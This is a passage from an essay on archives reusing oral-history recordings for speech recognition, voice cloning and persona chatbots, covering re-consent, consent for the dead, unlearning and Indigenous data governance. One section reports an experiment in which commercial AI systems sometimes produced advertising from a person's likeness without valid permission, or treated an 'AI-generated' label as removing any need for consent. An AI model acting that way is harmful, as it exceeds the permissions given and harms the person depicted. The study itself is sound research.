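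Her tape also contains information about people who may still be alive. She may have mentioned her daughter's childhood illness or named a young workmate who joined the union, and the interviewer is on the tape too. The GDPR protects any of them who are still alive, even though they never signed a form. A European archive that gave the transcript to a chatbot developer would have to consider what the chatbot might tell visitors about them.

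## Asking again, restricting and withdrawing

An archive that doubts whether an old form covers a new use can ask the narrator again, which researchers call re-consent. It is too late to ask the mill worker, but other people from the same project may still be alive. Suppose the interviewer also taped a weaver who was 24 in 1984. She is now 66, and the exhibition team wants to clone her voice as well.

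### How an archive could ask

The staff would first sort the interviews by the form each narrator signed. McCartney describes four versions at the University of Alaska Fairbanks, none of which mentions AI. The earliest, from the early 1980s, allowed use for "scholarly and education purposes", almost the same wording as the 1984 form. The 1990s version transferred narrators' title and copyright to the library, and a version from the early 2000s added the internet. The 2013 version, which the university's lawyers helped write, also protects the university if listeners misuse a recording.

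An archive with similar paperwork could sort its interviews into four groups: those with no release, those with a release for a stated purpose, those with a full transfer, and those with restrictions that the narrator wrote in. The last group should be separate because those narrators have already said what they don't want. Within each group, the staff should write to the oldest narrators first, even if this delays an exhibition, because they may die before a later request reaches them.

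The Alaska staff look for narrators through people they know in each community, social media, search engines, telephone directories and obituaries. The first letter should say that the archive has a recording and would like to talk about it. It should leave out what is on the tape, since somebody else may open the envelope.

Hearing a copy of her own voice would show the weaver what a voice model is like in a way a written description can't. Staff would first ask her permission to make the copy, use half a minute of the tape, and delete the copy at the end of the visit if she decides against the reuse. The copy should read a line from her transcript and then something she would never say, perhaps praise for the manager who closed the mill, because playing her only pleasant sentences would push her toward agreeing. For a chatbot, she could type the questions herself, including one about a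 subject the interview never covered, and read what the program makes up.

Some evidence suggests that sitting with people helps them decide. Haas, Madelli and colleagues (2026), in *Individuals’ preferences for future biological sample and genomic data sharing*, studied 18,212 people in an Australian genetic screening project, who could answer ten optional questions about later uses of their samples and data. Only 22.6% of those who enrolled alone on the website answered any of the questions, compared with all 132 people who went through them with a member of staff. Much of that gap came from the website's design, because most users never opened the page with the questions. But the accompanied group also chose "unsure" less often, in 2.5% of answers compared with 7.2%, while their share of yes answers (69.3%) was close to the overall figure (65.8%). The staff seem to have helped people make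 up their minds without steering them towards yes.

After the demonstration, the archive could ask the weaver about each of the five uses separately:

| Use | What to ask her | What to show her first |
|---|---|---|
| Training a speech recogniser | May the archive train transcription software on your tape? May a company sell the result? | An automatic transcript of her own interview, mistakes included |
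| General speech corpus | May the archive publish clips for anyone to download? | An example corpus, with a warning that nobody can recall the copies |
| Cloning a voice | May the museum copy your voice? Only to read your own words, or new text too? Who keeps the file? | The test copy |
| Retrieval system | May a museum play your recorded answers in reply to visitors' questions? | A clip that fits its question, and one that doesn't |
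| Persona model | May a program answer as you? Only on subjects you discussed? | Its reply on a subject she never discussed |

The form also has to ask who may use the tape. In the Australian project, 78.2% of the people who answered would let universities use their data, but only 33.7% would let companies. *Evaluating the Consent Preferences of UK Research Volunteers* reports that 58% of respondents would let the same researcher go on studying the same disease without asking again, but 61% wanted to sign a new form if a different investigator took over. If the weaver lets the archive train a recogniser and a company later offers to buy the training clips, she would probably expect another letter asking for her consent.

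### Tiered, dynamic and meta-consent

Tiered consent lets the weaver accept some uses and refuse others on a form. But she fills in the form only once, and it can list only the uses the archive had thought of by then.

*Authority and the Future of Consent in Population-Level Biomedical Research* describes dynamic consent as an IT-based system in which people can agree to new uses, change earlier permissions or pause contact for a while. The Australian project used such a system, and 272 of the 4,081 people who made choices on its website later changed at least one. About 60% of the changes came within an hour of the person's first answer, probably in the same sitting. Many of the later changes followed a prompt. Forty-two people made changes in the week after they received their test results, and 43 after an email warned them that the site was closing.

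An archive that relies on narrators in their eighties to log in to a website would therefore learn of few changes of mind. *Critical consideration towards broad consent by patient experts* recommends a simpler arrangement called dynamic broad consent. People give a general permission, receive regular notice of finished and planned studies, and can then withdraw from one study or all of them. An archive could do the same with a yearly letter. Of the Australians who answered, 57.5% wanted to be told every time the project shared their data.

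Meta-consent asks people how they would like to be asked for consent. Ploug and Holm (2017), in *Eliciting meta consent for future secondary research use of health data*, tried it in Denmark with a smartphone app. For each type of data and research, users chose whether to decide on every project, agree to broad categories, always allow the use or never allow it. The aim was to let people focus on the requests they cared about, since too many requests may lead people to answer out of habit.

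Of the 1,000 Danes invited, 221 finished choosing their settings, typically in under five minutes. For private commercial research, 62.0% wanted to decide every time, compared with 29.9% for public research. Only 4.1% refused commercial research outright. Those who finished were probably more comfortable with technology than the average Dane, and because this was a trial, their choices did not affect how anyone's data was used.

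People also disagree about how often researchers should ask. In *Attitudes of Longitudinal Study Participants and Members of the Public*, a survey of 1,510 people, 41.7% wanted to decide each time researchers shared their data, and 39.0% thought one question on the original form was enough. Another 8.9% wanted only to be told, and 5.4% saw no need to ask at all. Any single rule would disappoint a large group, which is a good reason to let people choose.

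The weaver might choose "always" for the archive's own recogniser, "ask me each time" for a clone and "never" for a chatbot. "Ask me each time" stops working if she dies or develops dementia, so the form should also ask whether she would then want requests refused or answered by a person she names.

### What happened when researchers asked again

Medical researchers have more experience of re-consent than archivists do, and they have counted how many people agree. In 2008 the US National Institutes of Health began requiring the scientists it funded to send genetic data to a federal database. Participants in a long-running study of ageing and dementia had not agreed to that, so Ludman, Fullerton and colleagues asked 1,340 of them for new consent (*Glad you asked*, 2010). Of these, 1,159 (86%) agreed, 152 declined and 29 turned out to be ineligible.

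The researchers then surveyed some of the people who had agreed, and 69% said it was very important to have been asked. An opt-out system was unacceptable to 40%, and 67% rejected a system that would only notify them. The survey left out everyone who had declined, and those people probably cared at least as much about being asked. The participants also still met the researchers regularly, so finding them was easy.

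An archive's position is closer to that of Cote, Harrison and colleagues (2014), in *Re-contacting participants for inclusion in the database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP)*. They tried to reach people from three inactive lung cancer studies in Detroit, some of whom had heard nothing from the researchers for ten years. Of 2,471 participants, 627 had died and 11 had refused any further contact. The team posted forms to the other 1,833 and telephoned those who did not reply:

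- 775 people (42.3%) signed;
- 678 (37.0%) could not be found;
- 252 (13.7%) said on the telephone that they would sign, but never returned the form;
- 98 (5.3%) refused;
- 30 (1.6%) were too ill.

Nearly nine in ten people who gave a clear answer said yes, about the same rate as in the ageing study, but getting an answer was difficult. Interviewers made 8.6 telephone calls for each signed form, and the work cost about $47.60 for each person they tried to reach. In nearly half of the calls with a recorded conversation, the participant had forgotten taking part in the original study.

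*Respecting Autonomy Over Time* (Wallace, Gourna and colleagues, 2015) reviewed other attempts to ask participants again and found similar rates of agreement. In an international heart disease project, 93% of 1,409 participants accepted academic genetic research and 91% accepted commercial genetic research. In a British ageing study, 197 of the 224 people or families researchers could approach agreed. People asked about a real study tend to be more permissive than people answering a hypothetical survey, perhaps because they know and trust the researchers.

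Asking again also has drawbacks for the people who receive the letters. In a survey of cancer patients that Wallace and colleagues cite, 58% called re-consent a waste of time and money, yet 51.7% said they would feel respected and involved if researchers asked them. Some patients must have held both opinions. An archive could reasonably ask rarely and make each request worthwhile.

These results are encouraging for Request A, which resembles this kind of research, but they are weak evidence about Requests B and C. The Detroit ethics board let the researchers share data from the 627 dead participants because nobody could easily tell whose data it was. That reasoning fails for a cloned voice, because the exhibition team wants visitors to connect it with a particular woman.

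### What the Alaska archive learned

The University of Alaska Fairbanks at first asked speakers for permission before posting their recordings. It then began posting recordings whose speakers it could not trace, and staff will remove one if anyone objects. McCartney reports that people soon got in touch because they had found a grandparent's voice. One woman called in tears after spending a morning listening to her grandmother, who had died before she was born. Staff asked these relatives to sign a release, and none refused.

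Posting the recordings was a better way to find families than searching for them. But most of the people who called had been pleased by what they found. McCartney's account would not include relatives who avoid the internet, or those who would have disliked a recording but never came across it.

One family allowed only limited use. Staff had four fragile glass discs of a man and a woman singing and talking in a dialect of Unangam Tunuu, an Aleut language. An anthropologist had recorded the couple in Seattle after their release from a Japanese prison camp at the end of the Second World War. Their son had never heard his father sing, and he wept when staff played him the recording. But his parents had led tragic lives, and he feared that strangers would misuse their voices. He let the archive keep the discs and allow visitors to listen in its offices, but not copy them or put them online. When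 a film company later asked for the audio, he refused again. Staff have since applied his answer to new requests without asking him each time.

A community set more detailed limits on recordings of a ceremony that McCartney calls the Spring Dance. Its elders listened to them and returned four lists:

- recordings that anyone may hear and copy;
- recordings that visitors may hear only in the office, in one particular month;
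- recordings with the same limits, which visitors may copy only with the Tribal Council's permission;
- recordings that visitors may hear only with the Council's permission.

The rule about the month follows the community's custom of singing those songs at one time of year. An archivist can obey it by checking the calendar, but a model trained on the songs would retain what it learned all year, so respecting the rule would require leaving the songs out of the training data.

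Permission can also change when an organisation's leaders change. Two Iñupiaq organisations agreed that the library could put 2,377 recordings of elders' meetings online. New board members then asked the library to wait until a group of Iñupiaq speakers had reviewed them. The staff agreed, and several years later they were still waiting. The delay keeps the recordings from the elders' grandchildren, but it was possible only because nobody had yet published them.

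### Opt-in, opt-out and the people who never answer

Suppose an archive has 1,000 interviews, each with a different narrator, and wants permission to train a speech recogniser on them. For 500 of the interviews, it traces the narrator or, if the narrator has died, someone who can answer for them. All 500 people receive the archive's letter, and 270 say yes, 30 say no and 200 don't reply.

Under an opt-in rule, the archive uses only the interviews with a yes. Under an opt-out rule, it uses everything except the interviews with a no. It could also take a middle course and count silence as permission only where the letter reached somebody. To compare the three, suppose that the 700 people who gave no answer feel the same way as those who replied, so that one in ten would object:

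| Rule | Interviews in the training set | Included against the person's wishes | Willing people left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in | 270 | 0 | 630 |
| Silence counts if the letter arrived | 470 | 20 | 450 |
| Opt-out for everyone | 970 | 70 | 0 |

The Detroit figures show that differences of this size are realistic. Opt-in produced 775 participants out of 1,833. Counting silence after contact as consent would have produced 1,057, and a full opt-out 1,735. At the Detroit cost per person, writing to 1,000 people would cost about $48,000, not including any demonstrations by the archive.

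The assumption about the 700 is the weak point. If a quarter of them objected, the full opt-out would include 175 people against their wishes. Cote and colleagues suspected that some of the 252 people who promised to send a form but never did were politely refusing.

The people missing from the responses also differ from those who answer. The Detroit team reached 72.2% of living white participants compared with 55.6% of living Black participants, and 68.3% of women compared with 48.5% of men. It had more trouble finding people who had been under 50 when they joined, perhaps because they moved more often. The team got signed forms from about 56% of living white participants and 32% of living Black participants. Among people who gave a clear answer, however, willingness did not differ significantly by race.

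An archive that trained a speech recogniser only on opt-in interviews would disproportionately exclude speakers whom existing software already understands badly. This is a serious argument for opt-out in projects like the one Simmons and colleagues are preparing with Black elders' interviews. But opt-out would also enrol these same people most often without their knowledge. Tracing more people would reduce both problems, and an archive could spend more of its budget on the groups that are hardest to trace.

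Researchers have sometimes treated silence as permission on a large scale. When a Norwegian health study added genetic research, it contacted 61,426 participants by post and other means, and only 1,185 (1.9%) withdrew. In Detroit, where people had to answer, 11% of those who gave a clear answer refused. Some of the Norwegians may have trusted the study more, and some may never have opened the letter, but researchers can't use silence to tell them apart.

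Defenders of opt-out can reply that most people don't mind, that those who don't answer are often indifferent, and that strict opt-in excludes recordings of people whose addresses have been lost. In *Opinions of the UK general public and stroke survivors*, all 16 people in two focus groups accepted the proposed use of patients' records for medical research, although two objected to sharing them with companies. European data protection law does not accept silence as consent, so a European archive that relied on silence would need another legal basis, such as archiving in the public interest.

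For Request A, silence seems good enough if the letter arrived, the clips stay on the archive's own computers and the archive will leave out anyone who objects before the next round of training, because a person wrongly included would lose little. Requests B and C need a definite yes, because an archive that misread the weaver's silence would be attributing words to a living woman without her consent. A public corpus also needs a definite yes, since anyone could use it to clone her.

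### Recording the answer so that software can obey it

A signed letter in a filing cabinet will not stop a program from using a file. Ren (2026), in *Consent as Continuing Governance*, proposes five controls that would stay attached to a licensed likeness:

- scope: someone checks each use against the purposes, channels and dates that the person allowed;
- provenance: users can trace where a file came from and how others have changed it;
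- attribution: audiences learn that AI made the work and who holds the rights;
- settlement: the operator records each use and any payment due;
- revocation: the person can narrow or withdraw permission, and later requests fail.

Ren's sample records are a few lines long. Each lists the permission's status, who granted it, the permitted purpose, the dates it is valid and whether the person has withdrawn it. An archive could keep one such record for each of the five uses.

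Ren then tested whether AI systems would follow these records, using pictures of the author's own face. In most of the 1,014 runs, one of five commercial systems received a picture, a licence record and a fictional company's request to use the picture in a conference programme or a skincare advertisement. When the instructions included the rule that every use needed valid permission, the systems allowed all 60 authorised requests in the main English-language test and none of the 300 unauthorised ones. Without the rule, they wrote advertising material in 12 of 75 runs that lacked valid permission. Nine of the 12 came from ChatGPT, which added a warning about the licence each time. In all 12, the permission was missing, unverified or limited to another purpose, and no system wrote any advertising material in this test when the record showed that the person had refused or withdrawn permission.

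The systems made a stranger mistake when no licence existed but a record described the picture as AI-generated. They approved 5 of 30 such requests, and 8 of 30 when the record also named the company as the file's copyright owner. The picture was a recognisable portrait of Ren, but in all 13 approvals the system reasoned that an AI-generated picture did not show a real person, so nobody's permission was needed.

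An archive could run into the same error. It labels a clone of the weaver's voice "AI-generated" to be honest with visitors, but a program might treat the label as proof that the voice belongs to nobody. The archive may also own the copyright in the tape. Recording an explicit refusal for every use she has not approved would be safer than leaving the entry blank, because no system approved a request under the stated rule when the record showed a refusal.

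The experiment is small. Its author, Ren, is the only subject, each combination of conditions ran three times, and the tests did not cover audio, attribution or settlement. Ren also has an interest in the outcome, because he works on a commercial project with the company Volcengine to license artists' likenesses for AI. The results show that the mistake can happen, but not how common it is. A record can also only restrain people whose software reads it.

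### Withdrawing a recording from software

Suppose the weaver agrees to the clone and changes her mind a month after the exhibition opens. If the museum made an instant clone, deleting the reference clip ends the cloning on the museum's computers. Staff would also have to delete the sentences they had already generated. Anybody with another copy of the tape could still clone her voice.

Deleting the recording would not disable a trained adapter. The museum and the company that trained the adapter would both have to delete it and any backups. Before training starts, the contract should name everyone who will receive a copy and set a deadline for deleting it.

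It is much harder to remove her from a model trained on data from thousands of people. Pistilli and Trevelin argue in *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) that companies often can't see the original training data, so they don't know whom to ask for consent or whose data to remove.

*IDSISA* (2026) describes SISA, a method that takes less computation than retraining the whole model. Developers have to choose it before training. They divide the data into *M* separate groups, called shards, and train a model on each. If all the weaver's clips are in one shard, they retrain only that model, which takes roughly 1/*M* of the computation, or about a twentieth with 20 shards. However, each model performs worse because it learns from a small part of the data. *IDSISA* lets the models learn from one another, but a deletion then means retraining every model that her clips could have influenced.

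Other researchers try to remove a person by adjusting the finished model, which they call machine unlearning. *Towards Privacy-Preserving ASR* (Ok, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested this by trying to remove five speakers from a speech recogniser trained on 100 people reading English aloud. The test used a program that guesses from the recogniser's internal signals whether a speaker was in the training data. It scored 60.1% on the five speakers before the removal and 52.6% afterwards, almost the same as for a recogniser never trained on them (52.7%). After the removal, the recogniser transcribed speakers outside its training data slightly better than before. Some older methods left it getting more than 99% of the five speakers' words wrong.

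The experiment used five volunteers reading prepared sentences, an easy case compared with hundreds of survivors on noisy tapes. But it shows that a speech recogniser can reveal whose recordings trained it, even though it doesn't reproduce their voices. That would be harmless for most mill workers, but if the training set consisted of testimony about abuse, it could reveal that someone had testified.

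Voice models can copy people who were never in their training data. In *Do Not Mimic My Voice*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) retrained a cloning model from scratch without ten of its speakers. When they gave the retrained model a clip of one of the ten, its copies scored 0.687 for similarity, compared with 0.708 before retraining, so removal had given those speakers almost no protection.

*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun et al., 2026) separates two goals that help to explain this result. Untraining aims for a model that is statistically indistinguishable from the one developers would have built without the weaver's clips. Unlearning aims to remove a whole ability, by approximating a model that never trained on any example of it. If the weaver's clips include every recording of her voice in the training data, the two goals are the same, and Kim's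 retrained model meets both. It can still copy her because it learned from other people's recordings how voices vary.

The weaver needs the model to stop imitating her, which requires changing what it does with her clip. Kim and colleagues trained their model to respond to a removed speaker's clip with a voice that changes at random. A fixed disguise, such as a higher pitch, would be easy to reverse. The similarity score fell to 0.169, about the same as for recordings of two different people, while copies of other speakers became only slightly less accurate. The method also worked on a speaker who was not in the original training data.

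The same method did worse on a newer model. In *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard*, Lee, Shin and Lee (2026) found that it took 430 hours of training on two graphics processors and reduced similarity only from 0.657 to 0.510. Their own method, TruS, needs no training. It compares the model's internal signals for the blocked voice with the average for other speakers, and subtracts part of the difference while the model is speaking. TruS reduced similarity from 0.668 to 0.488 for people outside the training data. That is still above the 0.45 threshold that the Turkish company uses to accept a voice as genuine, though the two scales may not be comparable.

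TruS works only if the operator keeps a sample of the weaver's voice to recognise her, so she would have to hand over a recording to stop others from using one. The model in the experiment is open source, so anyone running their own copy could leave the block out. Kim and colleagues also note that blocking one voice may interfere with people who sound similar, and the weaver's daughter might be one of them.

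Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) explain in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* why neither removing training data nor blocking outputs can give a guarantee. A model can still produce something similar to the removed data, and no one can anticipate everything users will do when deciding which outputs to block. The researchers still expect both methods to be of limited help. If a narrator withdraws, an archive can therefore promise to stop using her voice and to delete its files, but it should not promise that nobody will be able to imitate her.

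If a developer built a persona model by training a language model further on the weaver's transcript, an unlearning method might appear to remove the transcript and then fail when the developer prepared the model for use. Companies often quantise a model, which means rounding its weights to fewer digits so that it runs on cheaper machines. In *DurableUn*, Khan and Sohel (2026) tested seven unlearning methods on a language model and found that this rounding brought back forgotten material even after the model had passed checks at full precision. None of the seven combined thorough forgetting, good general performance and resistance to rounding.

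*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports better results for a newer method. After similar rounding, a measure of how much of the removed text the model could still repeat word for word rose from about 1 to 6 in a test on news articles and stayed below 1 in a test on books. An archive would have to ask for such a test on the version visitors use. It can avoid the problem by requiring the developer to supply the transcript in the prompt instead of training the model on it.

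## Who may decide when the narrator is dead

The weaver can listen to a copy of her voice and reject it, but the mill worker died in 2011, so someone else has to answer the three requests for her tape. Her daughter, the archive and possibly a wider community each have some claim to decide. If the dead can't be wronged, though, the archive doesn't need anyone to speak for her and only has to consider how reuse would affect the living.

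### Whether anyone can wrong the dead

The philosopher George Pitcher described the dead as "so much dust", in a passage that Franchitti quotes in *I Owe It to Her*, and asked how anyone could wrong dust. Ernest Partridge argued in 1981 that nobody can, for reasons that *The interests of the dead* summarises:

1. An interest has to be somebody's interest.
2. After a death, there is no longer a person to have it.
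3. So the dead have no interests.

Partridge concluded that the living owe the dead nothing, since there is nobody to owe it to. Joan Callahan defended a similar view in 1987. Joel Feinberg held instead that some interests can outlast their owner, much as an estate's debts and claims do. An executor can still collect money owed to the dead person, and an interest in one's good name might survive in a similar way.

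Pitcher's own answer, as Hauskeller (2017) explains it, is that the victim is the person who used to exist, so the interest has an owner. If somebody breaks a promise to you after your death, or falsely accuses you of a crime, they wrong the person you are now. This does not require a later event to cause an earlier one. If a mill closed in 1990, the closure may have made it true that a 1984 strike was the mill's last, without changing anything the strikers did. Similarly, a chatbot that makes up opinions for the woman on the tape in 2026 would make it true of her that somebody would one day misrepresent her.

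Critics object that her life would have gone the same way, and that an event can't harm someone if it makes no difference to their life. They may be in the majority, as Heathwood (2025), in *Posthumous Harm*, has the impression that most people doubt that events after your death can harm you. But Pitcher argued both that we can harm the dead and that we can wrong them, and an archive needs only the second claim. A neighbour who secretly reads your diary wrongs you even if you never find out and your life goes no worse.

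On Pitcher's view, the archive would wrong the mill worker if it let Request C's chatbot credit her with opinions she never expressed, assuming that, like nearly everyone, she cared what people thought she had said. On Partridge's view, the archive can't wrong her, but it could still mislead visitors, distress her daughter and make other weavers less willing to record interviews. Those are good reasons against a careless chatbot, but they don't cover every case. Suppose an archivist slipped a false confession of theft into the file of a woman with no living relatives, where nobody would ever act on it. Most people would think the archivist had wronged her as well as acted unprofessionally, and Partridge can explain only why the act was unprofessional. Pitcher's view therefore seems safer, because if the archive adopts it and is mistaken, visitors lose a chatbot but still have the tape.

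American courts act in some ways as if the dead had rights. They honour certain wills that order the destruction of property, even though living people lose by it, and some states let the right of publicity continue after death. Smolensky, writing in the *Hofstra Law Review*, attributes such rules partly to a desire among the living to honour the wishes of the dead. Somebody could share that desire and still agree with Partridge, so the rules do not settle the argument. An archive can likewise follow a dead narrator's recorded wishes without settling it.

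### What relatives can decide

Most archivists would begin with the daughter. She may be her mother's heir, a witness to what her mother wanted, and someone the chatbot might talk about. Each role gives her a different kind of say in the decision.

An heir receives whatever copyright the narrator still had. If the 1984 form transferred all of it to the archive, the daughter inherited none, although she may be able to end the transfer. If the form was only a licence, the copyright passed on with the rest of her mother's property, perhaps to a second husband or a church. Whoever owns it can license copying of the transcript but may never have met the narrator, while a friend from the weaving room who owns none of the copyright might know what she would have thought of a model that imitates her.

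The archive may therefore need a signature from one person and recollections from another. It would learn more about the narrator's wishes from open questions than from a consent form. It could ask whether she ever mentioned the interview afterwards, played the tape to anyone, or was annoyed when people quoted her. As with other evidence of what a person would have agreed to, the answers count most when they suggest she would have refused.

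Relatives don't always know a narrator's whole story. People sometimes tell an interviewer things they kept from their children, and a recording can contradict a story the family has told for decades. In 2016, British Library curators settled a dispute with the relatives of someone a narrator had described in an interview for a series on architects. The curators added a different version of events to the written summary, in square brackets. Readers can tell the two accounts apart, but a chatbot working from the same material might blend them and present the result as the narrator's own memory.

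When the British Library put interviews online, it wrote to living narrators and released the recordings if nobody objected within a set period, usually several months. If it knew that a narrator had died, it followed the terms of the original agreement. Anyone could complain through its takedown procedure. That is a reasonable way to publish what people said, but an agreement from the 1980s has no terms for generating speech that the narrator never recorded.

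At least one survey suggests that the public would not want relatives to give consent that the narrator never gave. In 2023 the legal scholar Masaki Iwasaki asked 222 people in the United States about making a digital copy of a woman who had died. If she had agreed to it while alive, 58% found the copy acceptable, compared with 3% if she had refused. For themselves, 59% did not want to be copied after death. The sample was small, and the imagined copy was not a museum exhibit. But if the figures are roughly typical, a dead narrator who never mentioned the subject is more likely to have opposed it than supported it.

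A relative's refusal therefore deserves more weight than a relative's permission. If the daughter objects to Request B or C, the archive should drop it. If she agrees, the archive has some evidence about her mother, but not her mother's consent. A veto over invented speech would not let relatives bury the narrator's politics or her account of a violent marriage, because people could still hear everything she recorded. That risk would be a strong argument against giving relatives a veto over the tape itself.

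The daughter can also object on her own behalf. Visitors to Request C's exhibit might ask how the narrator felt about her children, and any answer would be a statement about the daughter, who is alive. Neither a brother nor the copyright owner could waive that objection for her.

### What custody entitles an archive to

An archive will probably outlive a narrator's children, and it keeps the tape, the consent form and the correspondence in one place. In *Digital Dybbuks and virtual Golems*, a study of AI likenesses of Holocaust survivors, Kozlovski and Makhortykh (2025) ask whether institutions such as the Fortunoff Archive, a large collection of video testimony, should be able to consent on behalf of survivors who have died, or whether relatives or descendants should decide. They don't choose between the two.

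Custody of a recording is a weak basis for consenting on the narrator's behalf. A solicitor who stores a will must keep it safe but has no power to rewrite it. Similarly, an archive may preserve an interview, describe it, let people use it as the agreement allows, and refuse requests without asking anybody, but these powers don't make it the narrator's representative. The archive may also have its own interest in agreeing, because an exhibition with a talking model of a mill worker could attract visitors and donors.

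An archive is on firmer ground with a speech recogniser. In September 2024 RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster, announced that Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of the country, would use its archive recordings to develop language tools. RNZ's *Media collaboration to develop Māori language tools* (2024) lists four conditions:

- nobody makes money from access to the recordings;
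- RNZ supplies only unrestricted material that has already gone out on air;
- Te Hiku does not rebroadcast the recordings or reuse them in any form outside the agreement;
- a review checks whether the tools have become better at dialects and at names that people no longer use.

None of the conditions requires anyone to ask the speakers' families. That seems acceptable for something like Request A, because the speakers had already talked on the radio and a recogniser would not imitate them. The ban on other forms of reuse also rules out cloning their voices later. The University of Auckland Library reports that its Archive of Māori and Pacific Sound is also exploring automatic transcription with Te Hiku.

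Some narrators have no traceable relatives. The archive then has to decide, and leaving a request unanswered is also a decision. It could involve people from outside its staff, such as a retired worker from a different mill, and record its reasons. It could approve Request A this way. The lack of anyone to object would be a poor reason to approve Request B or C, because narrators with nobody to defend them would then be the easiest to imitate.

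### Te Hiku Media and the Māori recordings

RNZ was dealing with Te Hiku Media, which began as a radio station in 1990 and belongs to five iwi, or tribes, that include many of the speakers' own people. Pulitzer Center's *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People* (2022) describes its archive, which includes a recording of Raiha Moeroa, who was born in the late nineteenth century and whose Māori shows little colonial influence. Her grandson, Peter-Lucas Jones, runs the station.

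Jones wanted to digitise the archive so that Māori people who live far from their relatives could hear the language as elders spoke it. The local tribes gave him permission. *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (2022), Te Hiku Media's own article, reports that the station also met with elders and other native speakers in May 2013, and that they passed two resolutions that led it to go digital. The station decided against Facebook and YouTube because uploading the recordings there would have given those companies rights over them, and it opened its own site in 2014.

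The speech recogniser came later. In 2016 Jones began a project to interview native speakers in their nineties and provide transcripts for learners, but few people knew the language well enough to write them. Te Hiku explained its plans to elders, won their support and asked them to read phrases aloud, according to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*. It then offered $5,000 to the Māori group that submitted the most recordings. Within ten days, about 2,500 people had read some 200,000 sentences, or 310 hours of speech. The first recogniser was 86% accurate.

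Those readers knew what their recordings were for and could have declined. The people in the archive are a harder case. *Future-proofing te reo with data science* (Cleary, 2024) reports that Te Hiku built its recogniser from decades of archived radio as well as new clips. *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) reports that the training data grew from about 400 hours to 5,000, though some of it was English. The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* says that all the material in Te Hiku's models came with full consent.

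Somebody who spoke on the radio in 1992 can hardly have consented personally to training a speech recogniser, unless Te Hiku went back to ask. Pulitzer Center and *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* describe agreement from tribes and elders, but not from the families of speakers who had died. The community seems to have given permission on behalf of those speakers.

Te Hiku calls itself a kaitiaki, or guardian, of the recordings, not their owner. Under its licence, any benefit should return to the people the data came from, and Māori custom governs requests for access. Te Hiku does not release the data openly because outside companies have the resources to profit from open technology and most Māori people do not. Jones objected to the possibility of companies using Māori speech to build language lessons and then selling the language back to Māori people.

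Guardianship also continues after the community has given permission. In one round of training, engineers reduced the recogniser's error rate but made it worse at recognising a northern accent. Northern speakers pronounce the "wh" in words such as *whakarongo*, "to listen", like an English "h", and the new version misspelled such words or split them into nonsense. A company that looked only at the error rate would probably have released it. Leoni and colleagues explain that Te Hiku held it back until the team had fixed the problem, because Te Hiku answers to the five tribes.

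As of 2022, no other organisation had used the licence, and it was uncertain whether anyone could enforce it. A recogniser that helps the speakers' own descendants is also about the easiest use to justify. A model that imitated Moeroa would be harder to justify, and Jones would have to answer both as head of the guardian organisation and as her grandson.

### The Passamaquoddy cylinders

In March 1890 the anthropologist Jesse Walter Fewkes tested a wax-cylinder phonograph in Calais, Maine, before an expedition to the American Southwest. In three days he recorded songs, stories and words from members of the Passamaquoddy Tribe, mainly Peter Selmore and Noel Joseph. According to the Library of Congress's *Ancestral Voices*, the 31 remaining cylinders are the oldest surviving field recordings of their kind.

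The cylinders went to a museum at Harvard and, in the 1970s, to the Library of Congress. According to the Maine Secretary of State's *Passamaquoddy Wax Cylinder Recordings*, the Passamaquoddy did not learn about them until the 1980s, when they found that the public had been able to hear sacred material, including a funeral ceremony, for years. The Library gave the tribe cassette copies, but the wax was so worn that listeners could make out very little. The catalogue filed the songs under Fewkes's name and named Harvard as the rights holder.

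In 2015 engineers used newer equipment to extract much clearer sound from the recordings. The Library returned the digital files without expecting anything in exchange, and tribal elders identified what was on them and decided what to share. Anderson, Hudson and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance for Indigenous Collections and Indigenous Data*, report that the elders were willing to share over 70% of the recordings for public education, as long as the records included Passamaquoddy names and nobody used the songs commercially. Bangor Daily News' *The first recorded Native American songs were captured in Calais in 1890* (2019) reported that most of the recordings would stay offline because they were sacred. The elders may have agreed to share more since then, or the higher figure may include recordings that they share in other ways.

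The tribe stated its conditions in Traditional Knowledge Labels. Local Contexts, a non-profit organisation, designed them so that communities can write their own wording and libraries can display it in their catalogues. The Library of Congress's *Passamaquoddy description of the Snake song and dance* is the record for a song that Joseph performed on 18 March 1890. It has three labels, which require correct attribution, allow educational use and rule out commercial use. Elders also supplied the song's title and a transcription in their own language.

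The labels are requests and have no legal force of their own. Copyright in the cylinders has expired, so a company could download the snake song and train software on it, and the tribe would have to rely on persuasion or bad publicity to stop it. On the *Passamaquoddy Traditional Knowledge Labels* page of its website, Passamaquoddy People, the tribe calls itself the authority and custodian of the recordings, whoever their "legal owners" may be.

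The word "educational" is as vague on a label as it is on the mill worker's form. Nobody can ask the mill worker what he or she meant by it, but the Passamaquoddy Tribe still exists, so anyone who wants to build a voice model of Joseph can ask the tribe whether the word covers it.

A developer might also be tempted to complete the songs on the cylinders. Each cylinder holds only two or three minutes, so Fewkes recorded parts of songs, and software could make up the rest in something like Joseph's voice. The Passamaquoddy treat each song as a puzzle to interpret, according to Mukurtu's *Passamaquoddy People*, and language speakers, elders and children all take part. Dwayne Tomah, one of the roughly 12% of the tribe's members who speak the language fluently, translated the songs and recorded the snake-dance story again in his own voice. Listeners can follow it easily, and they can ask Tomah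 how he tells it. The exhibition team in Request B could do much the same by asking the weaver, or the narrator's daughter, to read from the 1984 transcript.

### The CARE principles and the speaker's own wish

Both projects follow the approach of the CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance released in 2019:

- Collective benefit: Indigenous peoples should gain from the use of data about them.
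- Authority to control: they have the right to govern that data.
- Responsibility: people who work with the data should be able to show how their work supports the community.
- Ethics: the community's rights and wellbeing come first at every stage.

Anderson and colleagues describe CARE as a complement to the FAIR principles, under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A clear recording with a full transcript and an open licence meets the FAIR principles very well and is ideal material for a speech corpus. An archive that also followed CARE would have to consider who gains from the corpus and who agreed to it.

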